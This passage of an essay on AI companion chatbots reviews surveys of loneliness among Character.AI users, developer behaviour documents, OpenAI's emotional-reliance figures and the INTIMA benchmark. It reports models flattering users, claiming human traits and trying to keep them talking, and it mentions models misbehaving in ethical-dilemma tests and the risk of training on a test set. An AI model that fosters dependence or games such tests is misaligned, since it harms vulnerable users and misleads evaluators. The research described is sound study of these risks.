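Surveys can reach such people, but working out cause and effect is much harder. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. People who gave companionship as their main reason for using it had lower well-being, with a coefficient of −0.48, or roughly half a standard deviation. The link was stronger among those who used it intensively or confided in it a lot. Overall, though, more intensive use went with higher well-being.

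People with fewer friends and relatives were also more likely to use the app for companionship. Loneliness may therefore lead people to use companions, rather than result from using them, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How people used the chatbot at the start did not directly predict their later well-being. But early intensive users tended to remain intensive users, and those who used it intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being.

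The researchers estimate the part of this link that runs through human contact by multiplying two coefficients. Intensive use went with less time in person (−0.17), and time in person went with higher well-being (about 0.14):

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

If chatbot use reduces human contact and less contact lowers well-being, one standard deviation more of chatbot use would lower well-being by 0.02 standard deviations through lost contact, which is very little. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because the second survey measured chatbot use, human contact and well-being at the same time. Someone who became depressed during the year might have seen fewer people and talked to the chatbot more. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey, and those who did may not be typical.

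*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Its statistical model accounts for about half of the variation in loneliness, but many of its variables, such as neuroticism and social network size, would also predict loneliness in people who had never used a chatbot. The amount of chatbot use did not predict loneliness directly.

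Liu and colleagues also measured how users saw their chatbot, including whether they found it similar to themselves and attractive as company. The link between use and loneliness varied with this social attraction. They sorted users into seven types, including some who had gained social confidence and others who risked further isolation, and concluded that no single design will suit everyone. Users' ideas about a companion may both reflect and affect what they get from it, as in the earlier experiment on chatbots' supposed motives.

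None of this evidence compares a companion that supports other relationships with one that doesn't, so the third position is still mostly a reasonable guess. But the studies give companies little reason to make companions more intimate, and somewhat more reason to protect the time users spend with other people. The grief that follows updates is a good reason to provide continuity. Mara should remember the sister, keep the same manner and give notice before she changes, but she shouldn't tell users that they need nobody else.

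### How developers write this into their documents

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both documents come close to the third position. They matter for companionship because most people in Kirk and colleagues' sample who had used AI for company or emotional support had used a general assistant.

OpenAI's Model Spec contains the "Respect real-world ties" section. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes another part, "No other objectives", which commits the company to optimising replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A long evening with Mara could count as beneficial or not, so the effect of this commitment depends on how OpenAI classifies such use. For teenagers, OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* adds a commitment to encourage offline relationships.

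Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, where people return because the friend improves their lives. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic says that it didn't design Claude for emotional support, but people use it that way.

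The constitution considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test is useful but hard to apply. Mara's user wants to stay in on Sunday. If the user said in January that she wished she saw more of her sister, Mara has some evidence that she wouldn't later endorse staying in. If she never mentioned this, Mara is guessing, and a companion that guesses too readily becomes paternalistic, which the constitution also warns against.

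Askell and colleagues avoid relying on a rule alone because a model trained to "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", even when this doesn't help, might learn that it is the kind of entity that "cares more about covering myself" than about the person. It could then behave defensively in other situations too. But a rule makes it easier for users to predict what the model will do, and outsiders can check whether the model follows it.

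The constitution also says that Claude may not always live up to it. Neither document binds a companion app that trains its own model. A published ideal is at most a reason to test how the model behaves.

### Measuring emotional reliance

OpenAI treats "emotional reliance" as a safety problem to test for. According to Search Engine Journal, the company defines it as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

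The estimate is uncertain because, as with acute distress, real cases are so rare that false alarms can easily outnumber them. The definition also leaves out people who are strongly attached to ChatGPT but whose lives seem to be going well.

OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. That is a smaller improvement, but it may be the better guide because it doesn't depend on an automatic grader. Both results cover only the model's replies, so they don't show whether users later relied on it less or felt better.

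### INTIMA and newer tests

An outside test could apply one standard to models from several companies. Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face published such a test, INTIMA, in 2025. Its 368 prompts cover 31 user behaviours towards chatbots, in four groups: how users describe the assistant's traits, how emotionally invested they are, how intimate the relationship is, and what makes them vulnerable. In one prompt, for example, a user might thank the chatbot for being a better listener than their friends.

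Another model then labels each reply. Replies that flatter the user, claim human traits or try to keep the user talking count as reinforcing companionship. Those that point the user to other people or decline to act as a person count as maintaining boundaries. The rest are neutral. Kaffee and colleagues tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4. All four reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries, though they differed in when they maintained them.

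The labels help describe a model, but they don't form a scale from bad to good. Mara's second reply to the message about Sunday would do very well on boundaries, yet it might hurt the user most. Her third reply would probably receive mixed labels because it stays in character but also draws attention to the sister. INTIMA also tests only replies to single messages, but a companion often yields only after the user has insisted several times.

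Newer tests fill some of these gaps. Pulipaka and colleagues' test uses longer conversations and also penalizes coldness. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on 100 prompts and found that relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. When they matched those scores to the versions in their trial, the typical 2025 model fell between the neutral version and the moderately relationship-seeking one, which produced the most attachment. This connects a test of replies to an effect on people, and INTIMA lacks such a link.

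### Whether the training holds in unfamiliar situations

A model that passes such a test may still behave differently in a conversation unlike anything in its training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this by measuring how older Claude models behaved in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas improved a model's score but made no difference in separate audits. Teaching the model to advise people about their own ethical problems worked better, nearly eliminating its misbehaviour in the test. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped.

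These results suggest that a company shouldn't train Mara on prompts like INTIMA's and then use INTIMA to test whether she has improved. She might learn to mention the sister when a user says "you're the only one who gets me", but still encourage another user to drop his friends in the middle of a long sea story. Training her on examples that explain why a person's other relationships matter might work better across different conversations.

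Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, sounded less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed it only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training can carry over, and Lindsey wrote that it often doesn't. Neither was about companionship, where a persona and months of chat take the model even further from the situations it was trained on.

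A company could keep some situations out of training and use them only for testing, such as a user whose family is cruel, a character written as jealous, a voice call late at night, or the three-hundredth message of a role-play. It would then need to try the result on people. Half of the users who agreed to take part could get a Mara who asks about the sister, and the other half could keep the Mara they already have. After six months, the company could compare how lonely the two groups are and how often they see other people. It should also check whether they still confide in Mara, because a user who is tired of hearing about her sister may stop telling Mara about her Sundays.
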